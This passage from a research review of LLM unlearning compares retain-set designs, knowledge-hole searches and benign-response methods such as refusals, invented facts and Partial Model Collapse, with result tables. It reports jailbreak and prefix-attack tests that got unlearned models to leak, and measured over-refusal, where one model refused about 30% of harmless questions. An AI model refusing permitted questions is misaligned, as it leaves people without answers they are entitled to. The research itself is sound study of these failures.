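*Opt-Out* (2024) selects entity neighbours from Wikipedia. For each person to be forgotten, it considers people whose pages link to that person's page and are linked from it, then picks the ten whose pages were most viewed over the past three years. The rule borrows an idea from other kinds of machine learning, where the most useful counterexamples are hard to tell from the real target. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, object to requiring mutual links. The page on the historian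 Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, his birthplace, but Florence's page does not link back. The rule would leave out Florence, although forgetting Varchi's birthplace might well affect what the model says about the city.

Sentence-form neighbours were the idea of Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* They first replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder, so that only the frame of the question remains. They then compare two frames, $s_1'$ and $s_2'$, with the formula

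$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(s_1', s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|, |s_2'|)}$$

where $\text{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" are two edits apart, and the longer one has 19 characters, so their similarity is 0.89. Two questions count as having the same form at 0.75 or above and as having different forms at 0.4 or below.

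### Which neighbours lose the most

Chang and Lee compared the three kinds on ten famous people, including actors, singers and politicians. They used 150 sensitive questions, 182 entity neighbours, 150 domain neighbours and 212 sentence-form neighbours. The entity and domain neighbours all had a similarity of 0.4 or less to the sensitive questions, so that any effect of sentence form would show up only in the sentence-form group. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, could answer every question correctly before unlearning.

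A method that forgets more usually damages more, so Chang and Lee adjusted each method's settings until its forgetting score was between 0.65 and 0.75. They scored answers by averaging four measures of wording, meaning, probability and factual agreement. Without any retain data in training, the groups lost the following shares of their original scores:

| Method | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Sentence-form neighbours |
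|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Sentence-form neighbours lost the most under all four methods, while entity and domain neighbours lost about the same amount under three of them. The method mattered more than the kind of neighbour, as the two methods that train refusals did far more damage to every group than the other two.

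Chang and Lee report the same ordering on TOFU, but the scores in their appendix contradict this. Under gradient ascent, the sentence-form neighbours fell from 0.997 to 0.646 and the domain neighbours from 0.973 to 0.565, so the domain neighbours lost more. They also lost more under both refusal methods, and there was practically no difference under NPO. Each of these TOFU groups has only 34 questions. Unless the table's columns are mislabelled, the evidence for their main finding comes from the ten famous people.

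To check that finding, they reworded each question three times. The sentence-form group still lost more than a group with different forms, but only by 2 to 9 points, so the effect evidently does not depend on the exact wording alone. They also compared questions of the same form about different subjects. Under gradient ascent, questions about people lost 51%, even though the model had to forget people, while those about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products lost 79% to 84%. The original model scored lower on those other subjects, so its knowledge of them may have been easier to disturb.

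Finally, they checked the gradients and found that, during gradient ascent on one group of questions, gradients grew faster for other questions of the same form than for questions of different forms. This is likely because making one birth date less probable also changes whatever the model uses to answer "When was X born?" for any person X. Conversely, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that when harmless fine-tuning brings forgotten content back, similar sentence form matters more than similar topic.

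### Which neighbours protect the others

Chang and Lee then used each group in turn as the retain set in training, with either an ordinary retain loss or a KL penalty. The table shows how much each group lost, averaged over the four methods from their detailed scores:

| Retain data in training | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Sentence-form neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 66% |
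| Entity, ordinary loss | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Domain, ordinary loss | 57% | 55% | 62% |
| Sentence-form, ordinary loss | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Entity, KL penalty | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Domain, KL penalty | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Sentence-form, KL penalty | 54% | 54% | 58% |

With the KL penalty, sentence-form neighbours were the best retain data for all three groups. With the ordinary loss, they were by far the best for their own group and about as good as entity neighbours for the domain group, but entity neighbours were better for the entity group. Some of the 47% may come from training on the test questions, because Chang and Lee used the same groups for training and testing. This overlap cannot explain why sentence-form neighbours also protected the other two groups.

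Domain neighbours, the kind that TOFU uses, helped little. With the ordinary loss they reduced the damage by one to four points, and with the KL penalty two of the three groups did worse than with no retain data. Choosing better neighbours reduced over-forgetting in this experiment, but even the best retain set left the model with only about half its original score on questions it should have answered as before.

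### Mixing neighbours, and pairing them

Chang and Lee's results might be a reason to use several kinds of neighbour together. Bushipaka and colleagues tested a mixture using data about 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, whom they consider more realistic subjects for a deletion request than celebrities. The data had 98 sensitive pairs, 364 about entity neighbours, 1,144 about domain neighbours and 293 about general knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of it, then applied gradient difference, NPO or DPO.

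They conclude that a single kind of neighbour is not enough and recommend a diverse retain set, but their results support this only weakly. Domain neighbours consistently preserved more utility than entity neighbours, while entity neighbours allowed more forgetting under gradient difference and NPO. The balanced mixture of the two did not improve on both. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the entity set had 657 pairs, counting general knowledge, and the domain set had 1,437. Each pass through the larger set repeats the sensitive pairs more often, so the kind of neighbour, the amount of data and the length of training changed together.

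Bushipaka and colleagues also do not test Chang and Lee's claim about sentence form. They had no separate sentence-form group and instead tried to write all their new questions in a similar style. The average similarity to the sensitive questions was 40%, which is Chang and Lee's threshold for different forms.

Bushipaka and colleagues' results on sampling are more useful. They tested the common practice, taken from TOFU, of drawing one retain pair for each forget pair, and found that it produced hardly any forgetting in four passes. Going through all 1,801 retain pairs and repeating the 98 forget pairs alongside them worked much better, but it also meant that the model trained on forget pairs 7,204 times instead of 392. When they ran DPO with one-to-one sampling for 100 passes, which trains on forget pairs 9,800 times, it reached a forgetting score of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78, compared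 with the original model's utility of 0.73. The main problem with one-to-one sampling therefore seems to be that training stops too early.

They also changed which questions were paired, while keeping the amount of data the same. In their modular method, a question about Varchi always appears with related retain questions, such as ones about Florence or other historians. Under DPO, this improved forgetting by 12% over arbitrary pairing, with no loss of utility. The improvement under NPO was small. They suspect that related pairs give more consistent gradients, but did not test this.

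*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) isolates the effect of retain data more cleanly by comparing purpose-built neighbour questions with general Wikipedia text, using the same forget set and methods. The purpose-built set raised the score on neighbour questions from 0.564 to 0.584 with gradient ascent and an ordinary retain loss, and from 0.603 to 0.616 with a KL penalty. The forgetting score barely changed in either case. These gains of one or two points are small given the work of building a new retain set for every deletion request.

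### Searching for knowledge holes

All these tests depend on guessing in advance which knowledge is at risk. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions automatically to find what they call knowledge holes. A hole is a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set.

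They generated two groups of questions. For the first, a language model wrote harmless questions using keywords from the harmful examples. If an example explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. These questions did not depend on how any unlearned model behaved.

For the second group, Ko and colleagues trained another model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model assigned most of the reward for a question $q$ and the unlearned model's response $r$:

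$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question}\\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish}\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c(q,r)$ ranges from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse responses. Further terms rewarded varied questions, so that the search would not keep returning the same one. Ko and colleagues kept only questions with a reward of 10, then removed near-duplicates and questions that the forget set could help answer.

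They tried three methods on a Mistral model with 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and used RMU's released model for WMDP's biology material. The percentages for the two groups are the shares of questions on which the unlearned model's answer got the lowest possible quality rating, 1 out of 10:

| Method | Keyword questions | Questions found by search | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
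|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers and retain loss | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO + retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The highest figure, 98.7%, is the one in the paper's abstract. It represents 74 out of 75 questions, all of which were in the test because the search had already found that the model failed them. It shows that a search can find such questions, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

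The keyword questions are better evidence of how often unlearned models fail, since nobody selected them for failure. The original models never got the lowest rating on these questions, while the unlearned models got it on roughly a third to three-quarters of them, even though MMLU accuracy changed by less than three points. One of RMU's failures was on a question about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, which a biology student might ask. RMU used WikiText as retain data, and the other three methods used TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Both are distant from the forgotten material, so these results do not show how many keyword questions a model would fail after training on close neighbours.

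### Adding the holes to the retain set

Ko and colleagues first tried to repair one of the unlearned Mistral models by fine-tuning it on the questions the search had found, without any forget loss. With an ordinary loss, the model no longer gave any lowest-rated answers to the keyword questions, but 10% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful again. A fresh search found new questions, and the model failed 65.5% of them. With a KL penalty, the failure rate on new questions was only 15%, but 90% of the answers to harmful prompts were harmful. The penalty had restored the original model's behaviour, including what unlearning was meant to remove.

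They then started again from the original model and put the holes in the retain set. The first retain set had been 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The new one had 600 questions from the search, 100 keyword questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. After unlearning, they searched for new holes, replaced the 600 questions and repeated the process. The retain set always had 817 questions, so only its contents changed.

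In the first round, the failure rate on keyword questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, although the model had trained on most of those questions. The rate then rose to 65.2% in the second round and fell to 27.6% in the third. The failure rate on newly found questions stayed between 87% and 95% throughout. The first repaired model's average rating rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 out of 10, even on the 600 questions it had trained on.

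Ko and colleagues conclude that developers need to predict which knowledge is at risk before unlearning. Chang and Lee's sentence forms offer one way to do this, since a developer can find questions with matching forms without first searching a damaged model for knowledge holes. None of these studies tests whether a retain set of questions that share the forget set's sentence forms leaves fewer holes.

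### Harmless questions only

The neighbour questions in these retain sets are all non-sensitive, however close they come to the forget set. *Opt-Out*, like Chang and Lee, chooses questions about people other than those the model should forget. Ko and colleagues remove any question that the forget set could help to answer. A model could therefore answer every neighbour question perfectly and still disclose what Brekke's father did.

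The mixed prompts of Jeung and colleagues are a partial exception, because they train the model to say "I don't know" to one question while answering another. But this training depends on someone being able to label each question as sensitive or not. Hu and colleagues mention one that is hard to label, which asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential biological weapon.

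Hu and colleagues also leave open what a model should say when a question is clearly sensitive. An unlearned model that imitates one trained only on the retain data may invent an answer, while a standard refusal may reveal that there was something to forget.

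## 2024 to 2025: adding benign responses to sensitive questions

Early unlearning work aimed for little or no reply to sensitive questions. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) as making a model output whitespace in response to harmful prompts. In 2024 and 2025, more researchers began training models to give specific kinds of benign responses, such as refusals or invented facts.

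### What the retain loss leaves open

If training could change a model's answers to one question without affecting its answers to any other, the retain loss would not influence answers to a sensitive question $x_f$ outside the retain set, because it covers only questions in that set. The forget loss does involve $x_f$, but in gradient ascent and NPO it depends only on the probability of the original answer. When that probability falls, the total probability of other responses rises by the same amount, but neither loss affects which responses become more likely.

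Suppose someone asks what Oda Brekke's father did for a living. The original model discloses the profession with probability 0.7, gives a benign response with probability 0.2 and produces gibberish with probability 0.1. Unlearning then lowers the probability of disclosure to 0.001. The table compares three ways to distribute the remaining 0.999 between benign responses and gibberish. Lower values are better for both losses.

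| Model | Leak | Benign | Gibberish | Gradient-ascent loss, log p(leak) | Benign loss, −log p(benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.36 | 1.61 |
| Almost all gibberish | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | −6.91 | 6.91 |
| Original proportions | 0.001 | 0.666 | 0.333 | −6.91 | 0.41 |
| Almost all benign | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.002 |

The retain loss is also the same for the last three models, so the old objective has the same value for all three. Adding a cross-entropy term on the benign response, $-\mu\log p(y_b\mid x_f)$ with some positive weight $\mu$, gives them different values. In this idealised setting, the term would remove the leak even without a forget loss. The probabilities sum to 1, so a model that gives benign responses 0.998 of the probability has only 0.002 left for all other responses.

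The table groups all benign responses together, but a real training pair contains one specific response. A loss on "I don't know" also penalises "I have no information about him", even though that reply is equally acceptable.

In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so ordinary retain data has some effect on the answers to sensitive ones. For example, Zhang, Lin and colleagues got fluent wrong answers from NPO with a retain loss. But this effect is unreliable. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) prints replies to a MUSE News question about the new number of a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model trained with gradient difference replied with a BBC disclaimer about external websites, and one trained with NPO and a retain loss began to praise God. Even the retain-only model gave a string of codes. None of these replies discloses the number, so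 they would all count as successes on a forgetting score.

### Forget data or retain data

The benign term has the same form as the retain loss, so a developer could add it by putting sensitive questions with benign responses into the retain set. None of the researchers discussed in this section clearly describes doing this, and some of their definitions rule it out.

Liu, Dou and colleagues allow any prompt and response as retained data if neither is in the forget set or contains harmful text. This excludes a harmful question paired with a refusal, because the question is in the forget set. *LACUNA* (2026) defines the retain set as "benign prompt-output pairs" on which the model's outputs should stay similar. A refusal might count as a benign output, but the prompt would not be benign, and the model's original output to it has to change. Qiu and colleagues define retained data as all the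 training data outside the forget set, so a refusal would qualify only if the model had already trained on it.

*ConceptGuard* keeps the sensitive subject but changes the question. GPT-5 identified the concept behind each harmful pair, wrote a harmless question about the same concept and answered it in 180 to 250 words. *ReLearn* uses benign responses to the sensitive questions, but only as training targets in an augmented forget set. Its retain and general-purpose datasets are separate.

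Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, may come closest to using benign responses to sensitive questions as retain data. It repeatedly samples the model's answers to both forget and retain questions, and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. It also enlarges the retain set through "a similar filtering strategy". The simplest reading is that the added examples are good answers to retain questions. If they also included harmless answers to forget questions, RULE would fully qualify.

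The label matters most in evaluation, because model utility usually leaves out whatever counts as forget data.

### "I don't know"

The simplest benign response is a fixed refusal. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, include a version that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{I don't know}\mid x)\big]$$

together with a retain loss. Here, as in DPO, the refusal is only a training target for forget questions.

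The phrase "I don't know" is a grammatical reply to almost any question, so a model can easily learn to use it too widely. Chang and Lee's results already suggested this, since the two methods that trained refusals did the most damage to neighbour questions. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show where the damage falls on TOFU when a Llama-2-7B model forgets 20 authors. They compare refusal training, with a retain loss, to a retain-only model:

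| Questions about | Retain-only model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.976 | 0.773 |
| Real authors | 0.923 | 0.525 |
| World facts | 0.897 | 0.856 |

The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces. Scores fell most on questions about real authors, probably because these questions resemble the sensitive ones but are not in the retain set. Questions about world facts are also missing from the retain set, but they look less like questions about an author.

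Refusal training may also leave the knowledge in place. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. The models could still complete those people's biographies with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers suspect the models had simply memorised "I don't know", which had never appeared in their earlier training.

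### Invented facts

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MEOW*, distinguish hard from soft unlearning. After hard unlearning, a model refuses, returns a blank or produces nonsense, while after soft unlearning it gives an incorrect but understandable answer. They prefer soft unlearning because they think constant refusals would make a general-purpose chatbot worse to use.

The method uses another language model to generate several false versions of each fact to be forgotten. If the original answer is that Brekke's father was a locksmith, the false answers might be that he was a baker, a sailor or a dentist. The method then measures how strongly the target model has already memorized each false answer by cutting the answer off at successive points, having the model continue it, and comparing the continuation with the rest of the answer. It selects the false answers with the highest or lowest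 scores and fine-tunes the model on them with an ordinary prediction loss, without any retain data.

The table gives model utility and then forget quality on TOFU for Llama-2-7B. Before unlearning, utility was 0.62.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with refusals + retain loss | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.53, 0.29 |
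| *MEOW*, no retain data | 0.54, 0.99 | 0.52, 0.87 | 0.51, 0.63 |

DPO's near-zero utility is partly due to its settings and the length of training. In a separate experiment with 10 authors, Gu and colleagues found a utility of 0.46 for the same combination after 150 steps. *MEOW*, which uses invented facts, also lost between 13% and 18% of the original utility on this model, and up to 25% on the smaller Phi-1.5.

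Forget quality also favours models that invent facts, because it measures similarity to the retain-only model, which tends to guess. A model that has learned to refuse can score low even if it discloses nothing, so a low score is not evidence of a leak.

Hossain and Kagal compared three replacements more directly, using methods that edit a model's answers to specific questions. The replacements were the single word "dummy", a false answer, and an avoidant answer, which acknowledges the subject but gives no information about the forgotten fact. For example, the avoidant answer to a question about an invented author's popular book states a lack of information and mentions *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

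With IKE, an editing method that puts examples of the new answers in the prompt, only false answers passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05, with a score of 0.25. They also had the highest utility of the three, at 0.47, though avoidant answers were close at 0.45. The forget-quality test gives false answers an unfair advantage because Hossain and Kagal took them from TOFU, whose truth ratio uses the same answers to calculate forget quality. The edits therefore raised the probability of text that the test measures. Avoidant answers disclosed slightly less, as measured by overlap with the original wording (0.38 compared with 0.42).

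It is still unclear whether an invented answer is better for the person asking. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that a plausible false answer can be worse than an obviously uninformative one because it may mislead people. Their method, BLADE, sometimes produces strings that are not language, and they suggest converting these to "I don't know" after generation. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar filter in its experiments. Its unlearned models spread probability evenly over possible next tokens, and the surrounding software detects this and returns a fixed response. Such a filter avoids the over-refusal that comes from training on refusals, but anyone who runs the model without it will still see nonsense.

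The objection to invented answers seems stronger for facts about real people than Gu and colleagues allow. A user who reads that Brekke's father was a dentist cannot tell that the model made it up. A refusal is less helpful but avoids giving the user a false statement.

### Safe responses to harmful questions

When a question asks how to make a bomb, inventing a plausible answer is an odd goal, and a refusal is the natural benign response. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, combine refusals with unlearning and general retain data. Each item in their forget set has three parts: a harmful question $x$, a harmful answer $y_h$ and a safe refusal $y_s$. The retain set contains harmless questions with helpful answers. Their Safe Unlearning method minimises

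$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(y_h\mid x)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(y_s\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The first loss is similar to NPO and lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The second raises the probability of the refusal, and the third is an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The refusals are training targets within the forget set, and the retain set contains only harmless questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues include the refusals because a model trained only to avoid harmful answers would not learn how to respond to harmful questions. They include the retain set because a model trained only on the forget set might refuse harmless questions too.

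They trained models on 100 harmful questions and 1,000 general conversations. GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons for each harmful question, and a model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers. They tested the trained models on 100 other harmful questions, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The training data contained no jailbreaks. To measure over-refusal, they also asked the models 250 harmless questions that look harmful.

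| Model and training data | Manual jailbreaks that succeed | MMLU accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, retain data only | 74.2% | 59.7% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, refusals + retain data | 27.3% | 59.4% | 5.6% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 58.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1, retain data only | 67.8% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1, refusals + retain data | 54.3% | 67.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 67.4% | 29.6% |

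In the idealised example about Brekke, a loss on the benign response was enough to remove the leak, but for Llama-3.1, refusals and retain data stopped few of the jailbreaks. A whole harmful answer becomes unlikely if only its first few words are unlikely, and a jailbreak can often get past those words. Refusal training raised the perplexity of the harmful answers, which measures how unlikely their tokens are under the model on average, only from 1.71 to 1.74. Safe Unlearning raised it to about 589,000, so the forget loss evidently made the harmful answers far less likely than the refusals did.

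The method also raised over-refusal in Llama-3.1 from 10 to 74 of the 250 harmless questions (4% to 29.6%). This barely showed in MMLU accuracy, which fell by less than half a point. Training on refusals was probably not the only cause, since doing so without the forget loss left over-refusal at 4.4%, and RMU, which has no refusal targets, raised it to 11.6%. The same method caused a much smaller rise in Mistral. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced over-refusal by including harmless questions of this kind in the training data.

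### The question's own tokens

Krishnan and colleagues add a different kind of retain signal. They observe that a developer may want the model to forget the answer to a question, but the question itself is an ordinary sentence. Their loss therefore also trains the model to predict the tokens of the question:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(y_f\mid x_f)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_r\mid x_r)+\delta\,\mathcal{L}(x_f)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x_r)$$

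Here $x_f$ and $y_f$ are a sensitive question and its original answer, and $x_r$ and $y_r$ are a retain pair. The first two terms are the usual forget and retain losses, and the last two are prediction losses on the questions. In Brekke's case, training would make the model less likely to answer "locksmith" but keep it able to write the question "What did Oda Brekke's father do for a living?"

The probability of a question followed by an answer is $p(x_f)\,p(y\mid x_f)$. The new term directly trains only the first factor, so it is not equivalent to training on a benign response. Any benefit to the reply must come through parameters that the two factors share, perhaps because the model continues to process the words of the question normally.

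Krishnan and colleagues report that the extra losses make unlearning more stable and reduce the harm to question answering, especially in larger models. The losses might also help with failures like the one on Peleg and colleagues' spelling question about "Challenger". But the developer would first need to check that the questions don't contain facts the model should forget. For example, training on the tokens of a question about whether having a locksmith for a father shaped Brekke's plots would reinforce the fact that Brekke's father was a locksmith.

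### Partial Model Collapse

Fixed refusals and invented facts both require someone to write the desired response. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, instead use responses generated by the model itself. Researchers had found that a model that repeatedly trains on its own output gradually loses information and produces less varied text, a problem known as model collapse. Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), deliberately causes this collapse, but only for the sensitive questions.

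For each sensitive question $q$, the current model $p_t$ generates several responses $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A reward function $r$ scores them, and the method chooses one response, $\hat x$, with probability proportional to $e^{r(x_i)/\tau}$. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the highest-scoring response more likely to win. The next model is

$$p_{t+1}=\arg\max_{p}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\sim p_r}\big[\log p(x\mid q)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q\sim p_f,\;\hat x}\big[\log p(\hat x\mid q)\big]$$

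where $p_r$ is the distribution of retain pairs and $p_f$ the distribution of forget questions. The first term is an ordinary retain objective, and the second trains the model on its own selected responses. In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues simply choose the response with the highest reward.

The formal treatment assumes that no question occurs in both the retain and forget distributions, so the model should either keep or unlearn the answer to each question. A sensitive question with a benign response therefore cannot be retain data, and the chosen responses are training targets only for the forget questions.

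Their main theorem shows that if this process continues indefinitely, the expected reward approaches its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. It assumes that the original model has some chance of giving a maximum-reward response to each sensitive question, and that training involves no sampling or approximation errors. The theorem guarantees a benign response only if the reward function gives its highest score to benign responses alone.

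The reward function in most of their experiments does not do this. It is one minus the ROUGE-L overlap between the new response and the original model's most likely answer, so it gives the highest score to text that shares no words with the original. Suppose that the original answer about Brekke is "Her father was a locksmith". A benign reply such as "I don't know what her father did" shares a couple of words with it, while gibberish may share none. If the model samples two responses per round, always trains on the one with the higher reward and learns its new distribution perfectly, the probabilities change as follows:

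| Round | Leak | Benign | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The leak is chosen only if both samples are leaks, so the probability of a leak is squared in each round. Benign responses become more common at first, then gibberish replaces them. If the reward ranked benign responses highest, their probability would be 0.999 after five rounds by the same calculation.

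Real models behaved much as this example suggests. After PMC on TOFU, their replies were mostly hallucinations, gibberish or generic refusals such as "There is no public information". Llama-3.2-3B often ended up giving an empty reply, which gets the maximum reward because it shares no words with any other text.

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC by making three models forget 20 authors, trying 100 combinations of settings for each method. At a given level of utility, PMC made the models forget more than the baselines did, which included gradient difference, NPO and "I don't know" training. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one to two points with PMC. The largest reported drop on a general benchmark was Phi-1.5's, from 76.2% to 68.9% on easy science questions. PMC also resisted an attack that makes the model begin its reply with "The answer is:", which caused the "I don't know" baseline to leak a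 good deal.

Training on the model's own responses also helped preserve its normal use of words that appear in the forget set. A model that forgets someone is a carpenter should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. On Wikipedia text, NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average, compared with a model that had never trained on the forget data. PMC changed these probabilities little, and raised them as often as it lowered them. NPO also sometimes made the correct multiple-choice answer so unlikely that an attacker could find it by choosing the least likely option.

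As Scholten and colleagues emphasise, PMC does not need the true answer to a sensitive question. But its reward uses the original model's answer, which will often match the true one. Although the method avoids training directly against the private fact, the developer may still have to store a copy of it to calculate the reward.

Reisizadeh and colleagues later tested PMC on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found a higher cost. They sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would disclose the forgotten fact:

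| Method | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers | Score on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8% | 88.6% | 0.369 |
| Retain-only model | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0.382 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.369 |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.397 |

PMC leaked far less than the retain-only model, which can guess correctly given enough attempts. But its score on retain questions fell by more than a third. RULE did better on all three measures, although it is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method and they may have tuned it more carefully. Scholten and colleagues got their favourable results by searching extensively over settings, and PMC may be hard to use well without such a search.

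### Rewards and teachers

Using a reward removes the need to write a response for every sensitive question, but the scoring rule must still define a good response, which is difficult. Scholten and colleagues suggest that future rewards could favour refusals or penalise hallucinations and gibberish. Favouring refusals would require a reliable way to recognise good ones, which word overlap cannot provide.

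*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also depends on a reward. Its reinforcement learning method, PURGE, calculates the reward from an automatic check that the chosen information is gone. This makes the goal easy to verify, but gibberish could pass the check as easily as a helpful refusal.

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, replace the reward with a teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives an extra instruction, $c$, such as to politely refuse a request for a private person's details. The student, which is the model being trained, does not see this instruction. It generates a response $y$ to each sensitive question, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token:

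$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_\theta$ is the student's, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The retain loss is the same except that it uses retain questions and the teacher receives no instruction. On sensitive questions, the student learns to behave as the teacher does when told to withhold something, and on retain questions it learns to preserve the teacher's normal behaviour. Despite this similarity, Pang and colleagues treat the benign behaviour as part of the forget loss.

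The instruction has to keep working throughout the response. In one example, two teachers refused to disclose an author's birthplace when writing their own answers. But when the student had already begun to disclose it, one teacher strongly penalized only the first token and soon stopped penalizing the rest. Pang and colleagues test for this by measuring how much the instruction lowers the log-probability of each token in a leaking answer. They require an average reduction of more than 1 over both the whole answer and its second half, which makes a typical token at least 2.7 times less likely. If a teacher fails, they first fine-tune it briefly to refuse more consistently.

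On TOFU, *LEAF-OPD* had the best forget quality and model utility of the methods Pang and colleagues compared. On RWKU, its forgetting score was 34% higher than the next best, but its retention was only competitive. It uses no reward function, and they argue that it requires much less sampling than methods that learn from rewards. A developer still has to choose the instruction. The one in their example still produces a refusal, which withholds the harmless parts of an answer that methods such as *Decouple to Forget* are designed to keep.

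## 2025 to 2026: keeping the harmless part of a sensitive answer

Fixed refusals, invented facts and most self-generated responses replace the whole answer to a sensitive question, so they discard harmless information when only part of the answer is sensitive. Suppose someone asks how Oda Brekke's family shaped her novels. The original model answers that her father, a locksmith, read her drafts aloud, and that her mother, a chemistry teacher, checked the poisoning scenes. If the model only has to forget the father's profession, the best reply leaves out "a locksmith" and keeps everything else.

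### Public and private facts about one author

*To Forget or Not?* took an early step with KnowUnDo, a benchmark that divides questions about a single subject into an unlearn scope and a retention scope. The division is based on US copyright law, the California Consumer Privacy Act and the GDPR. For 60 invented authors, the model should keep the name, genre, birth details and awards, which help people understand a public figure's work, but forget the parents, email address and home address. It could therefore give Brekke's birthplace but not either parent's occupation. For 30 copyrighted books, the model should still be able to review or recommend a book, but not rewrite or extend it.

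The benchmark has 1,059 questions about authors and 1,590 about books. These are results for Llama-2-7B on the authors, where the two scores are the share of predictions that no longer match the original answer (unlearn scope) and the share that still do (retention scope):

| Method | Unlearn scope | Retention scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss on data from another domain | 97.7% | 2.4% |
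| Gradient ascent + retain loss on retention-scope questions | 90.4% | 66.0% |
| MemFlex | 83.0% | 81.8% |

Retain data from another domain did not help preserve public facts about the authors. *To Forget or Not?* proposes MemFlex, which updates only those parts of the network where the unlearning gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retention gradient.

Even the better results were fragile. Adding an ordinary instruction beginning "You are a helpful assistant" before each question lowered MemFlex's retention score to 68.7%, and lowered the score for gradient ascent with retention-scope questions from 66.0% to 29.4%. The models had evidently learned a boundary that depended partly on the text around the question.

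KnowUnDo also places each question entirely in one scope, so it doesn't help with the question about Brekke's family, whose answer contains both kinds of fact.

### Fluent answers that disclose nothing

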